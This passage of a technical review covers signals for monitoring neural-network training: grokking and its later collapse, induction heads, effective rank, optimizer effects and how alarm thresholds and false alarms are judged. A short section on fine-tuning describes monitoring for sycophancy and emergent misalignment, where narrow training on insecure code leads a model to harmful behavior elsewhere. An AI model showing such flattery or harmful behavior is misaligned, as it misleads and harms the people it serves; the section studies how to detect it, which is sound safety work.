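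Overlap is likely in practice because a network can acquire several skills in quick succession. The comparison also ranks measures by how well they reconstruct phases from recorded trajectories, so a high rank does not establish that a measure with a fixed threshold would give a useful lead time during a live run.

### Heavy-tail exponents

The heavy-tail exponent α is computed from a weight matrix alone, with no inputs or labels. For an N × M matrix W, one finds the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N and fits a power law to the largest of them:

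density of eigenvalues near λ ∝ λ^(−α), for λ above a cutoff λ_min.

When λ grows tenfold, the density falls to a hundredth of its value if α = 2 and to a ten-thousandth if α = 4. A small α therefore means that a few directions in the matrix are much stronger than the rest, which is a sign of strong learned correlations according to the theory behind the metric. In that theory, a matrix with α above about 5 or 6 resembles a random one, an α of 2 is ideal, and an α below 2 indicates overfitting.

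The value of α depends on the choice of cutoff, but multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change it. Prakash and Martin (2026) warn in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that a cutoff set too high leaves too few eigenvalues and makes α too large. They used WeightWatcher, a tool that selects the cutoff with the best fit. Estimating α is harder in small networks, since a matrix of width 128 has at most 128 eigenvalues, and only some of them are in the tail.

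### Anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin kept training two kinds of network long after the networks had generalized, and both eventually lost some of that generalization, which they call "anti-grokking". The first was an MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using AdamW without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked around step 1 million, then fell to about 50% by step 10 million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The second was a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, whose average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Both final accuracies are far above chance, which is 10% for digits and about 1% for addition, although the abstract describes both declines as collapses to chance.

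The exponent moved in opposite directions during the two collapses. The table shows its average over layers.

| Phase | Digits MLP | Modular-addition transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Before generalization | 4.0 | 4.10 |
| Peak test accuracy | 2.9 | 2.02 |
| After the collapse | 1.1 | 3.89 |

An alarm for an average α below 2 would detect the collapse in the MLP but miss it in the transformer. Applied to individual matrices, it would do worse, flagging four of the transformer's eight at peak accuracy and none after the collapse. Prakash and Martin attribute the rise in α to distorted spectra and caution that α may be unreliable in the collapsed transformer.

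Their main signal is instead what they call a correlation trap. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should then stay within a range that random-matrix theory predicts. A trap is an eigenvalue far above this range, and it can result from a few weights that are extremely large in magnitude. One weight in the MLP's first layer had reached −14.78.

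Neither network had any traps before the collapse. Afterward, the MLP's first layer had an average of 7.5 traps and the transformer had about 5 per matrix. So traps are the more consistent signal, but their presence alone does not show how serious the problem is. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the MLP had two traps in its first layer and one in its second at the end of training, although its test accuracy declined only slightly. Prakash and Martin report that the traps appeared at the onset of the collapse but give no lead time.

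A norm alarm designed for grokking would not help here. Without weight decay, the MLP's norm kept rising. In a second experiment with smaller starting weights, the average norm rose from 16.8 around peak accuracy to 27.6 during the collapse. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are nearly inactive, was about the same at peak accuracy as at the worst point of the collapse.

### When the output layer stops matching the representations

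Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, studied a more abrupt failure. They trained transformers on addition modulo 113. The Muon configurations used Muon for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the embeddings and the unembedding, which they call the readout. All nine Muon configurations generalized and later lost test accuracy, at least temporarily. So did four of the seven AdamW configurations that generalized, so the failure is not specific to Muon.

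To find the cause, they captured one failure in each of five runs and compared the network just before and just after a single update. The old readout still got at least 91% of test answers right on the new activations, while the fully updated network got between 1% and 66% right. Fresh readouts fitted to the activations of failed networks, using only training examples, got at least 98% of held-out answers right. The representations still contained the answers, but the network's own readout no longer decoded them correctly.

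The average activation vector had grown to a length above 10,000. Changing a readout weight vector by 0.001 along that direction therefore shifts its logit by more than 10 on every input. If the shift differs between answers, the network favors the same wrong answers whatever the question.

Rounding errors in cross-entropy, the same kind that cause slingshots, contributed to this. Janati and colleagues continued the five runs from step 6,000 with an accurate loss calculation, and none failed through step 100,000. When they instead cut Muon's learning rate tenfold, all five still failed.

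Accurate arithmetic did not prevent failure after the architecture changed. With a version of RMSNorm, all four new runs failed between steps 14,271 and 15,789, and updates to the embeddings caused the damage. This time, fresh readouts recovered between 3% and 94% of the held-out answers, so some of the representations had deteriorated too.

### The first alarm and the second transition

An alarm tuned to the first transition can correctly predict generalization but give no warning of a later collapse. ILDR, for example, depends only on differences between activations, so adding the same vector to all of them leaves it unchanged. It would therefore not detect the growing average activation that preceded the readout failures. Since fresh readouts could still separate the answers, ILDR would probably have stayed high while test accuracy fell, though nobody has measured it in these runs.

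ILDR might fall in the networks with RMSNorm, because the activations themselves became less informative. But a fall can also be noise. When Golwala extended one run to 30,000 steps, ILDR's standard deviation after grokking was still 62% of its mean, so an alarm set to detect a modest fall would often have gone off without a collapse.

Some metrics for the first transition could also detect the second if a team kept recording them after the first alarm and looked for a reversal. In the modular-addition transformer studied by Prakash and Martin, three Fourier frequencies held 28% of the embedding's energy before generalization, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse. The heavy-tail exponent also reversed in this transformer, but not in the MLP.

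The two kinds of collapse need different monitoring. The readout failures also ruined training accuracy, so they are visible in ordinary training curves. Anti-grokking leaves training accuracy at 100%, so detecting it requires held-out data or a signal from inside the network. Computing cross-entropy accurately would not have prevented anti-grokking in the digits MLP, which used mean-squared error and 64-bit arithmetic.

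When held-out accuracy falls, fitting a new output layer to the stored activations helps locate the problem. If accuracy recovers, as it did in the unnormalized transformers, the team can look for the fault in the original output layer. If it does not, the problem probably lies in the representations, and returning to an earlier checkpoint may be the only way to restore the lost skill without further training.

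## Monitors in language-model pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks small enough to train dozens or hundreds of times. Pretraining, a language model's main training run, costs far more, so researchers mostly study the few models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually sees each text only once during pretraining. Unlike grokking networks, it therefore has no long phase of memorizing a fixed table, so monitors have to detect other events.

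### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different language models learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combine several skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%, using about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training.

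They then compared the orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 over 45 pairs of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and harder reasoning.

| Models compared | Main difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
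| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | Size | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B | Generation | 0.93 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | Mostly prose or much more code | 0.87 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 12B | Size | 0.79 |
| Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B | Size, data and generation | 0.64 |

Liu and colleagues chose the models to vary size, data and generation, not the optimizer, so the correlations do not show that the order would stay the same after a switch from AdamW to Muon.

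The agreement also depends on when a skill counts as learned. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to 0.08 for one pair. With a threshold of 80%, a model whose accuracy peaks at 10% would count as having learned the skill at 8%, when it can still hardly do the task.

Models usually learn the components of a combined skill first, but in 22 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues checked, the model learned the combined skill before one of its components. An alarm that fires whenever this happens would therefore fire often in ordinary runs.

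They also estimated learning curves for combined tasks without testing the model on them, using its accuracy on tasks with similar internal representations. The estimates explained 68 to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, each estimate uses accuracy on the other tasks at the same training step, so the method fills in missing scores but does not predict later ones. It also builds each task's representation from prompts that the model answers correctly, so it cannot be applied to skills the model has not begun to acquire.

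### Induction heads and the loss bump

Early in training, transformers learn to continue repeated text by copying. If a text has mentioned "Ada Okafor" and later repeats "Ada", the model can predict "Okafor". It does this with two attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and copies it.

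*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the best-known evidence, from Olsson and colleagues (2022). In their models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training loss had a small bump. When the researchers changed the architecture to help these heads form, the transition came earlier, and even one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed.

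*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) connects the heads to the loss more directly. It reduces a small transformer to 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head, and the loss drops as those three grow. Training only those three gives nearly the same loss curve. This is good evidence that the induction head causes the drop in the toy model, but a bump in a large model's loss could have other causes, including a change in the learning-rate schedule.

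Measuring the heads directly is more specific. To compute the prefix-matching score, researchers feed the model a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, then average a head's attention from each token in the copy to the token that came after its match in the original. Because the sequence is random, ordinary knowledge of language does not help.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used this score to find a formula for when the heads begin to form:

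steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With C = 1,024, raising B from 16 to 128 moves the predicted start from about step 2,800 to step 1,300. But each step now processes eight times as many tokens, so the start moves from 46 million tokens to 170 million. A team that kept its old waiting time in steps would look too late, and one that kept it in tokens would conclude too early that the heads had failed to form.

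Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of this correlation arises because both counts grow with the number of tokens per step. Still, repeated runs with other random seeds gave similar timings, and model size made no significant difference.

The formula has no term for the optimizer or learning rate. It also predicts only timing, not the level of the score, which changes with the recipe as well. Larger batches led to weaker induction heads after a billion tokens, so a fixed threshold could miss them. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form, so the absence of an alarm would have been correct.

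### When the heads change

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads during the training of three models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At least three strong induction heads had appeared by 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. OLMoE's first published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much earlier.

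These timings are consistent with the formula, which predicts a start at about 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia 1B. That model's strongest induction head gave the right token 4 times the baseline attention at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion.

In each model, the heads present at the beginning and those present at the end shared only about a third of their combined members. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less. A monitor that followed only those two heads would have shown the skill disappearing even though other heads had taken over. Searching all heads at every checkpoint avoids this, although some heads that no longer met Xu's standard still contributed to copying.

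Xu also found an earlier signal in the effective rank of a head's output, which measures how many directions the output uses. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the effective rank rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's attention first exceeded 50 times the baseline at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint, so Xu describes effective rank as having a roughly 12-fold lead. But there was no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the head could have crossed that threshold soon after 1.1 billion, and the lead could be as small as twofold.

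A rise in effective rank does not identify the skill, because it also happens in attention sinks, which are heads that mostly attend to the first token of a text. Sinks can produce their own transitions. In OLMo, their share of all heads jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after induction heads had formed, while in OLMoE the share rose gradually. An alarm for abrupt changes in attention could therefore detect OLMo's sinks but miss OLMoE's.

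### Models without ordinary attention

Mamba, a state-space model, carries a running summary of the text forward and has no attention heads, so the prefix-matching score does not apply. Yet *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba uses the same induction algorithm as a transformer, with a short convolution that mixes neighboring tokens in place of the earlier attention head. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It also found that in Based, a model that combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, the convolution links neighboring tokens and the attention retrieves the answer. A monitor that looked for both kinds of attention head would miss the step performed by the convolution.

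One replacement is to compare Mamba's internal states at matching positions in a repeated sequence. Using this measure, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that Mamba needed longer contexts than transformers to show induction. A short test text that detects induction in a transformer could therefore miss it in Mamba.

Behavioral measurements transfer more easily. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher. All three architectures first learned how common each word is and then to use progressively longer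 phrases.

This is strong evidence that the architectures follow a similar course overall. But word frequency and common phrases explain most of the models' predictions, so two models could differ on a rare skill and still have a high correlation. A similar course also doesn't guarantee that Mamba's loss curve has the bump seen in transformers. A copying test at each checkpoint is a safer marker for a team that changes architecture.

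### Phases in the activations

Effective rank can also describe a whole layer's activations in any architecture, and it avoids the delicate sampling that the local learning coefficient requires. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured it in OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using the last layer's activations at the final token of each text sample. The loss fell fairly steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases.

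| Phase | Effective rank | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | The learning rate rises and the model produces repetitive text |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match short phrases from the training data |
| Compression | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions improves sharply |

An alarm triggered by a fall in effective rank would go off during warmup, long before the improvement on factual questions. Requiring a rise before the fall would avoid this, but the effective rank of OLMo-2 7B went through further rises and falls late in training.

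The phases have appeared in other training runs, but at different levels of effective rank. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models on formal logic before ordinary text. It found the same expansion and compression, at different times in different layers, but the models trained on logic first had a much lower effective rank in the middle and later stages. A threshold set on ordinary runs could trigger too early on these models.

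The starting weights also matter. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialized model trained on time series went through the warmup collapse, while one that started as a language model seemed to skip it. In the second model, the effective rank for text inputs fell from about 165 to 25 as its predictions of text got worse, so the drop in rank was a sign of forgetting.

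Li and colleagues used a small linear model to study what causes the phases. Compression appeared when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The common classes separated first, and the rare ones then had to share the available directions. Compression disappeared when they made the classes equally common, gave the model at least as many dimensions as classes, or replaced cross-entropy with mean-squared error. Under mean-squared error, the effective rank rose and leveled off. If full-sized models behave the same way, an alarm for compression would never fire under that loss, whatever its threshold.

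Changing the order of the data seems to have a milder effect. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text samples, either shuffled or sorted by measures such as word frequency, and kept the optimizer, learning rate and batch size fixed. They fitted a hidden Markov model to 14 weight statistics and found the same sequence of training phases under every order, but the time spent in each phase changed.

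Individual signals still depended on the data order. In models with up to 160 million parameters, shuffled data led to a late spike in the entropy of the output layer's singular values that was largely absent with the sorted orders. Setting an alarm on that spike would require baseline runs with the new data order.

### What changes under Muon

Most of these studies compare models without isolating the optimizer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated it in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* by training a 160-million-parameter language model with either Muon or Adam for 10,000 steps, using ten random seeds. They measured the singular values of its weight matrices throughout.

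Muon spread the strength of the matrices over many more directions than Adam did. Its spectra were flatter from the start of training and hardly varied between seeds, whereas Adam's fluctuated during training and depended more on the seed.

In a simplified example, a matrix stores the capitals of France and Italy in separate directions, and the French fact appears ten times as often, so its gradient is ten times stronger. Muon's update gives both directions the same strength, so the matrix learns both facts at the same rate. In line with this, Muon did better than Adam on rare facts in a knowledge test, while both did well on common ones.

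For example, a matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.2, calculated from the shares of their squares. A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. An alarm that fires above 2 would fire only for the second matrix. A team that set its baseline under Adam could therefore mistake an ordinary Muon run for an abnormal one.

As with the weight norm, a recipe that mixes optimizers needs a separate baseline for each matrix. Wang and colleagues got most of Muon's benefit by using it only for the feed-forward matrices and two of the four kinds of attention matrix. Their final validation loss was 3.586, compared with 3.565 for Muon on all hidden matrices and 3.924 for Adam.

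In the position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimizer can affect which solution a neural network reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. This is because the loss has many minima and optimizers take different paths through the weights. They urge researchers to choose optimizers partly for the solutions those optimizers tend to reach.

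One example from Pascanu and colleagues trains a small network on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits, one after another. From the same initial weights, Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for interactions between weights, produced activations with a lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW did, and the network forgot less of the earlier versions. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method, so readers cannot infer from them how large such differences are in language models.

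Shampoo's lower rank does not contradict Muon's higher one, because the Shampoo result concerns activations and the Muon result concerns weights.

### Comparisons within a run

Comparing a measure between two parts of the same network may transfer better to a new recipe than using its absolute level. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested this for the predictability of weight updates in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*. One of their measures is sign agreement, the share of weights that next move in the same direction as they last did. If four weights last moved up, up, down and up, and next move up, down, down and up, the agreement is 75%. Random signs would give 50%.

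The measurements covered image classifiers, with five architectures and six optimizer settings, and three Pythia models. In 29 of 32 training runs, the agreement was higher for small parameters, such as biases and normalization gains, than for the large weight matrices. A second measure, based on forecasts from a linear model of recent updates, gave the same order in all 32 runs.

The level of agreement varied much more. In an image transformer, Muon stayed near 50% agreement and Adam was mostly below SGD, even when Wang and colleagues compared the optimizers at the same training loss. An alarm set at 50% would therefore behave differently under each optimizer. Some optimizers with good final accuracy had high agreement and others had low agreement, so a higher level did not mean better training.

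The stable order is mainly useful for checking an unusual run. It has no demonstrated link to when a model learns a skill, and it can only be measured late. In the Pythia analysis, computing the agreement at one checkpoint required the weights from 5,000 steps later.

### Fine-tuning can reverse a signal

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of fine-tuning. The effective rank rose as the model learned first from example answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones, but fell during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check.

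A monitor designed to detect compression would therefore fire during the reinforcement-learning stage. The fall in effective rank was meaningful because it came with a narrower range of solutions. With 16 attempts per mathematics problem, the model did better after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before them, but with 256 attempts it did worse. However, the objective and the data changed together between stages, so this sequence cannot show which of them changed the effective rank. It also does not separate the effects of the learning rate, optimizer or base model.

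### Following one trait

Effective rank cannot show whether a model is becoming more flattering or more hostile. A persona vector is meant to track one such trait. To construct it, a team collects responses with and without the trait, averages the model's activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction v. If fine-tuning moves the average activation on a fixed set of texts from h₀ to h, the shift along the trait is

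(h − h₀) · v / ‖v‖.

This could suit a known risk such as sycophancy, but not a habit that nobody has thought to look for.

The size of the shift can't be compared directly across base models. Suppose the two groups of responses are 10 units apart in one base model and 2 units apart in another. A shift of 1 is then 10% of the distance in the first model and 50% in the second. Dividing by the distance corrects for this, but a new base model also needs its own vector. A high learning rate can also change the model so much that the original direction no longer represents the trait.

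Emergent misalignment is harder to monitor with a single trait vector, because training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, leads to harmful behavior in unrelated conversations. A team might look for the start of this change in the size of the gradients or the direction of the trained weights, but both depend on how the team fine-tunes the model.

Many teams train only an adapter, a small addition to each weight matrix, written as the product BA. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, so at rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Doubling b and halving a leaves the model unchanged, but it halves the gradient for b and doubles the gradient for a. Whether either gradient crosses a fixed threshold therefore depends on how the adapter's scale is divided between b and a.

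With a higher rank, even the directions become ambiguous. The columns of B can rotate while A changes to compensate, leaving BA and the model's answers the same, so an alarm on the angle of one column could fire without any change in behavior. Measuring the direction of BA avoids that false alarm and allows comparisons between adapters of different rank. The optimizer and learning rate can still change how quickly BA turns, so the alarm's threshold and the interval between measurements need to be calibrated for each recipe.

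## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and the definition of the event

A quantity can rank finished runs almost perfectly and still make a poor alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold set in advance and has to fire before the event. The grokking detector by Wang and colleagues, used earlier to illustrate the four parts of a monitor, is a good test case because they report both its ranking and its alarm performance.

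### Measuring the misfit

The detector starts from the 19 quantiles described earlier, recorded every two steps. Wang and colleagues joined several successive readings into each vector. Within each window of 500 steps, they fitted a matrix that maps each vector to the next, kept its ten main patterns, and used them to reconstruct the whole window from its first vector. The residual is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the vectors. The residual uses only training examples, so it doesn't measure generalization directly.

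Suppose each vector is a single number, and the window contains −4, −2, −1 and −0.5. Each value is half the previous one, so repeatedly multiplying the first value by 0.5 reconstructs the window exactly, and the residual is 0. If the last value is −3 instead, the best-fitting multiplier is 0.62, which gives −4, −2.5, −1.5 and −0.9, and the residual is 0.40.

### Ranking runs and raising alarms

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. The curve plots the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen run with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

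On Wang and colleagues' held-out seeds, the residual's AUROC was 0.93. With 5 grokking runs and 12 others, that corresponds to ordering 56 of the 60 possible pairs correctly. The table shows how three alarm rules performed on the same runs. Each threshold is a multiple of the run's own baseline, and an alarm counts as a catch only if it fires before test accuracy reaches 99%.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
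|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues fixed the tenfold rule in advance. It caught 80% of the grokking runs but raised false alarms in 50% of the others. If 10 of 100 runs were going to grok, an alarm with these rates would catch 8 of them and raise 45 false alarms. The rates are also uncertain, since 6 false alarms in 12 runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 21% to 79%.

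A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise false alarms or miss events if its threshold is badly placed. Suppose three grokking runs peak at 30, 40 and 50 times their baselines, and four runs that don't grok peak at 5, 12, 15 and 20 times theirs. The AUROC is 1 because every grokking run peaks higher than every run that doesn't grok, but an alarm set at 10 times baseline also fires in three of the four runs that don't grok. With other seeds, the grokking runs might peak at 7 to 9 times baseline and the others at 2 to 4. The same alarm would then never fire, although the AUROC would still be 1.

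On another set of seeds, the tenfold rule fired in none of the 5 grokking runs and none of the 11 others, so its false-alarm rate was zero only because it never fired. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule is sensitive to the choice of seeds and that these runs do not validate its threshold.

A curve through the three rules in the table could enclose an area of at most 0.80, so the AUROC of 0.93 must come from scoring the runs differently. The difference is probably also due to timing. A residual that rises after the network has generalized can still count toward a whole-run score, but an alarm that late counts as a miss.

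An accurate monitor may give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares when the predicted and observed rates of misaligned behavior first crossed 6%. In the 24 held-out runs where both crossed that threshold, the predicted rate crossed earlier in 4, at the same step in 16 and later in 4.

### Why total weight norm ranked well but stayed silent

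Wang and colleagues also compared the residual with the total weight norm under different protocols. They first ranked 22 runs by each signal's highest value. The norm had an AUROC of 0.98 and the residual 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

This is consistent with the residual's 0.93 because the alarm compares each run with its own baseline, while this ranking uses the raw peak. In the main set of runs, the residual's average peak was 0.78 without weight decay, where the networks did not grok in time, and 0.63 with a decay coefficient of 1, where they did. Ranking by the raw peak therefore tends to place runs that did not grok in time above those that did.

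The norm probably ranked the runs so well because it reflects weight decay. In the main set, every run without grokking had a decay coefficient of 0.5 or less, while nearly all the grokking runs had one of 1. A score that reflected only the recipe would separate these groups well, even with no information about when a network will generalize.

For the alarm comparison, Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each signal on one set of seeds, aiming for false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs. They applied the thresholds to other seeds, which included 4 grokking runs and 5 non-grokking runs. The residual detected 3 of the 4 grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, and the norm raised no alarms.

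Both norm results are possible because a ranking depends only on how the runs' norms compare with each other, while an alarm depends on how they compare with a threshold. If the norm never reaches the alarm threshold in any new run, the alarm cannot fire, however well the norm ranks the runs. Wang and colleagues caution that a fully fair comparison would require thresholds adapted to each signal's range.

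### Which runs count as false alarms

A false-alarm rate also depends on which runs are counted as having no event. Wang and colleagues trained for at most 6,000 steps, but they report that some networks without weight decay generalize only after more than 500,000 steps. If such a run is stopped at 6,000 steps, any alarm in it counts as false, although it might only be very early.

Howe distinguishes among runs that ended too soon, runs in which the network learned the wrong structure, and runs built so that the skill cannot form. For the last kind, Howe trained small language models on text without repetition, where copying does not help prediction. In 10 such runs, an alarm on the attention head that normally forms before copying never fired.

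Howe then designed a language in which the same head helps predict ordinary text. The alarm had produced no false alarms in the original language, but in this one it fired in all 10 runs where copying could not form. Requiring early signs of copying at the same checkpoint removed all 10 false alarms and still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs that learned to copy.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found a similar problem with Fourier concentration. They set the alarm to fire when the score rose three standard deviations above its average over a window at the start of training. With a 2,500-step window, it fired early in all 14 transformers that grokked, but it also fired in all 7 that never grokked.

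In the MLPs, the alarm fired as soon as the baseline window ended in nearly every run, including all five networks trained on random labels. Lengthening the window from 2,500 to 10,000 steps therefore cut the median lead time from 10,000 steps to 2,500. The lead time depended on the choice of window rather than on any change in the network.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of metric, window and threshold on the MLPs. Only one, an alarm on the gradient norm with a window of 5,000 steps, fired early in all 15 grokking runs and in none of the five random-label runs. They call this result exploratory, since a search over 63 combinations can find a good one by chance. Even if they had tested only this combination, zero false alarms in five runs would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 52%.

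### Transfer and intervention

Wang and colleagues tested their residual beyond modular addition. The tenfold rule also fired on modular multiplication, but with less warning. It failed in some variants of addition, including one that trained on half of the table. With a decay coefficient of 1, the residual's peak also rose with model size, averaging 0.24 in a small transformer, 0.63 in the standard one and 0.84 in a larger one.

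None of these checks changed the optimizer for a grokking network. Wang and colleagues computed the residual for image classifiers trained with SGD and AdamW, but those runs had no grokking transition to detect. The study therefore provides no evidence that the alarm works under SGD or Muon.

They also tested whether a high residual marks a sensitive period. When they added 1% noise to the weights during high-residual windows, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps differed from the undisturbed run by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for low-residual windows. When they sorted the disturbed runs by weight norm instead, the low-norm windows showed more damage than the high-norm ones. The residual therefore contains information about sensitivity that the total norm does not.

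Acting on the alarm didn't help, however. Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate when the alarm fired in one group of networks, and at a fixed or random step in others. The alarm-triggered cut brought no reliable speedup, and 1 of the 10 networks that received it failed to grok, compared with none in the other groups. One failure is weak evidence of harm, but this experiment gives teams no reason to change training automatically when the alarm fires.

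### When the event happens

Lead time depends on both when the alarm fires and when the event occurs. Networks sometimes reach high accuracy and then lose it, so Wang's Muon study reports both the step at which held-out accuracy first reaches 95% and the step from which it stays at or above 95% until training ends.

In five AdamW runs, the first crossing came at step 2,372 on average, and accuracy became stable at step 4,488 on average. An alarm at step 3,000 would come 628 steps after the first crossing but 1,488 steps before accuracy became stable. A paper could therefore report this alarm as a failure if it defines the event as the first crossing, or as an early warning if it defines the event as stable accuracy.

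A separate comparison used eight runs per optimizer. The table adds the lead time for an imagined alarm at step 2,000.

| Optimizer | First crossing | Sustained crossing | Lead to first crossing | Lead to sustained crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 | 388 | 2,932 |
| Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 | −250 | −250 |
| Muon without scaling | 1,630 | 1,630 | −370 | −370 |
| Muon without scaling, one Newton–Schulz round | 1,395 | 3,800 | −605 | 1,800 |

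The version with one Newton–Schulz round is the fastest to first reach 95%, but it takes more than twice as long as standard Muon to reach 95% and stay there. If the event is defined as the sustained crossing, the monitor would seem to give much more warning for this version than for standard Muon, but only because the network took longer to settle.

Raising the learning rate can move the first crossing and the sustained crossing in opposite directions. In another set of Muon runs, raising it from 0.0003 to 0.003 moved the first crossing from step 5,481 to step 881, but moved the sustained crossing from step 5,481 to step 6,631. A team that tested a monitor at both learning rates could therefore conclude that the event came earlier or later, depending on which crossing they used to define it.

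A requirement that accuracy stay high until training ends becomes stricter the longer a run lasts. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* instead requires 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations. This definition does not depend on the length of the run, but it does depend on how often the team evaluates. Three evaluations span 200 steps if they are 100 steps apart and 1,000 steps if they are 500 apart.

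A definition that requires only a short period of high accuracy may also miss later relapses. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers for 50,000 steps under two recipes. The baseline used AdamW with a weight decay coefficient of 1. Among other changes, the modified recipe fixed the length of the activation vectors, initialized the embedding with Fourier features and used no weight decay. All 25 networks under each recipe passed 95% test accuracy at some point.

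| Outcome | Baseline | Modified recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average first crossing | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Fell back to 95% or below at least once | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Above 95% at the end | 23 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The modified recipe was faster and had fewer relapses, but fewer of its networks ended above the threshold. Hampton and colleagues decided to analyze the relapses only after seeing the results. They recommend that future studies commit in advance to reporting both first crossings and a measure of sustained or final accuracy.

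Whether an alarm is early or late also depends on the accuracy threshold that defines the event. In the first-passage study, Truong and colleagues trained 29 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. All of them first reached 95% accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty reached 99% by step 4,760, but the other nine took between 5,700 and 46,880 steps because their accuracy kept oscillating. An alarm at step 4,500 would come after every network had reached 95%, but between 1,200 and 42,380 steps before those nine reached 99%.

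The right definition of the event depends on what the team will do with the warning. If the team is worried about a dangerous skill, the first crossing matters, because a checkpoint saved then may already have the skill. If the team is waiting for a useful skill before it stops training, it needs evidence that the skill will last.

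## How to validate a monitor across recipes

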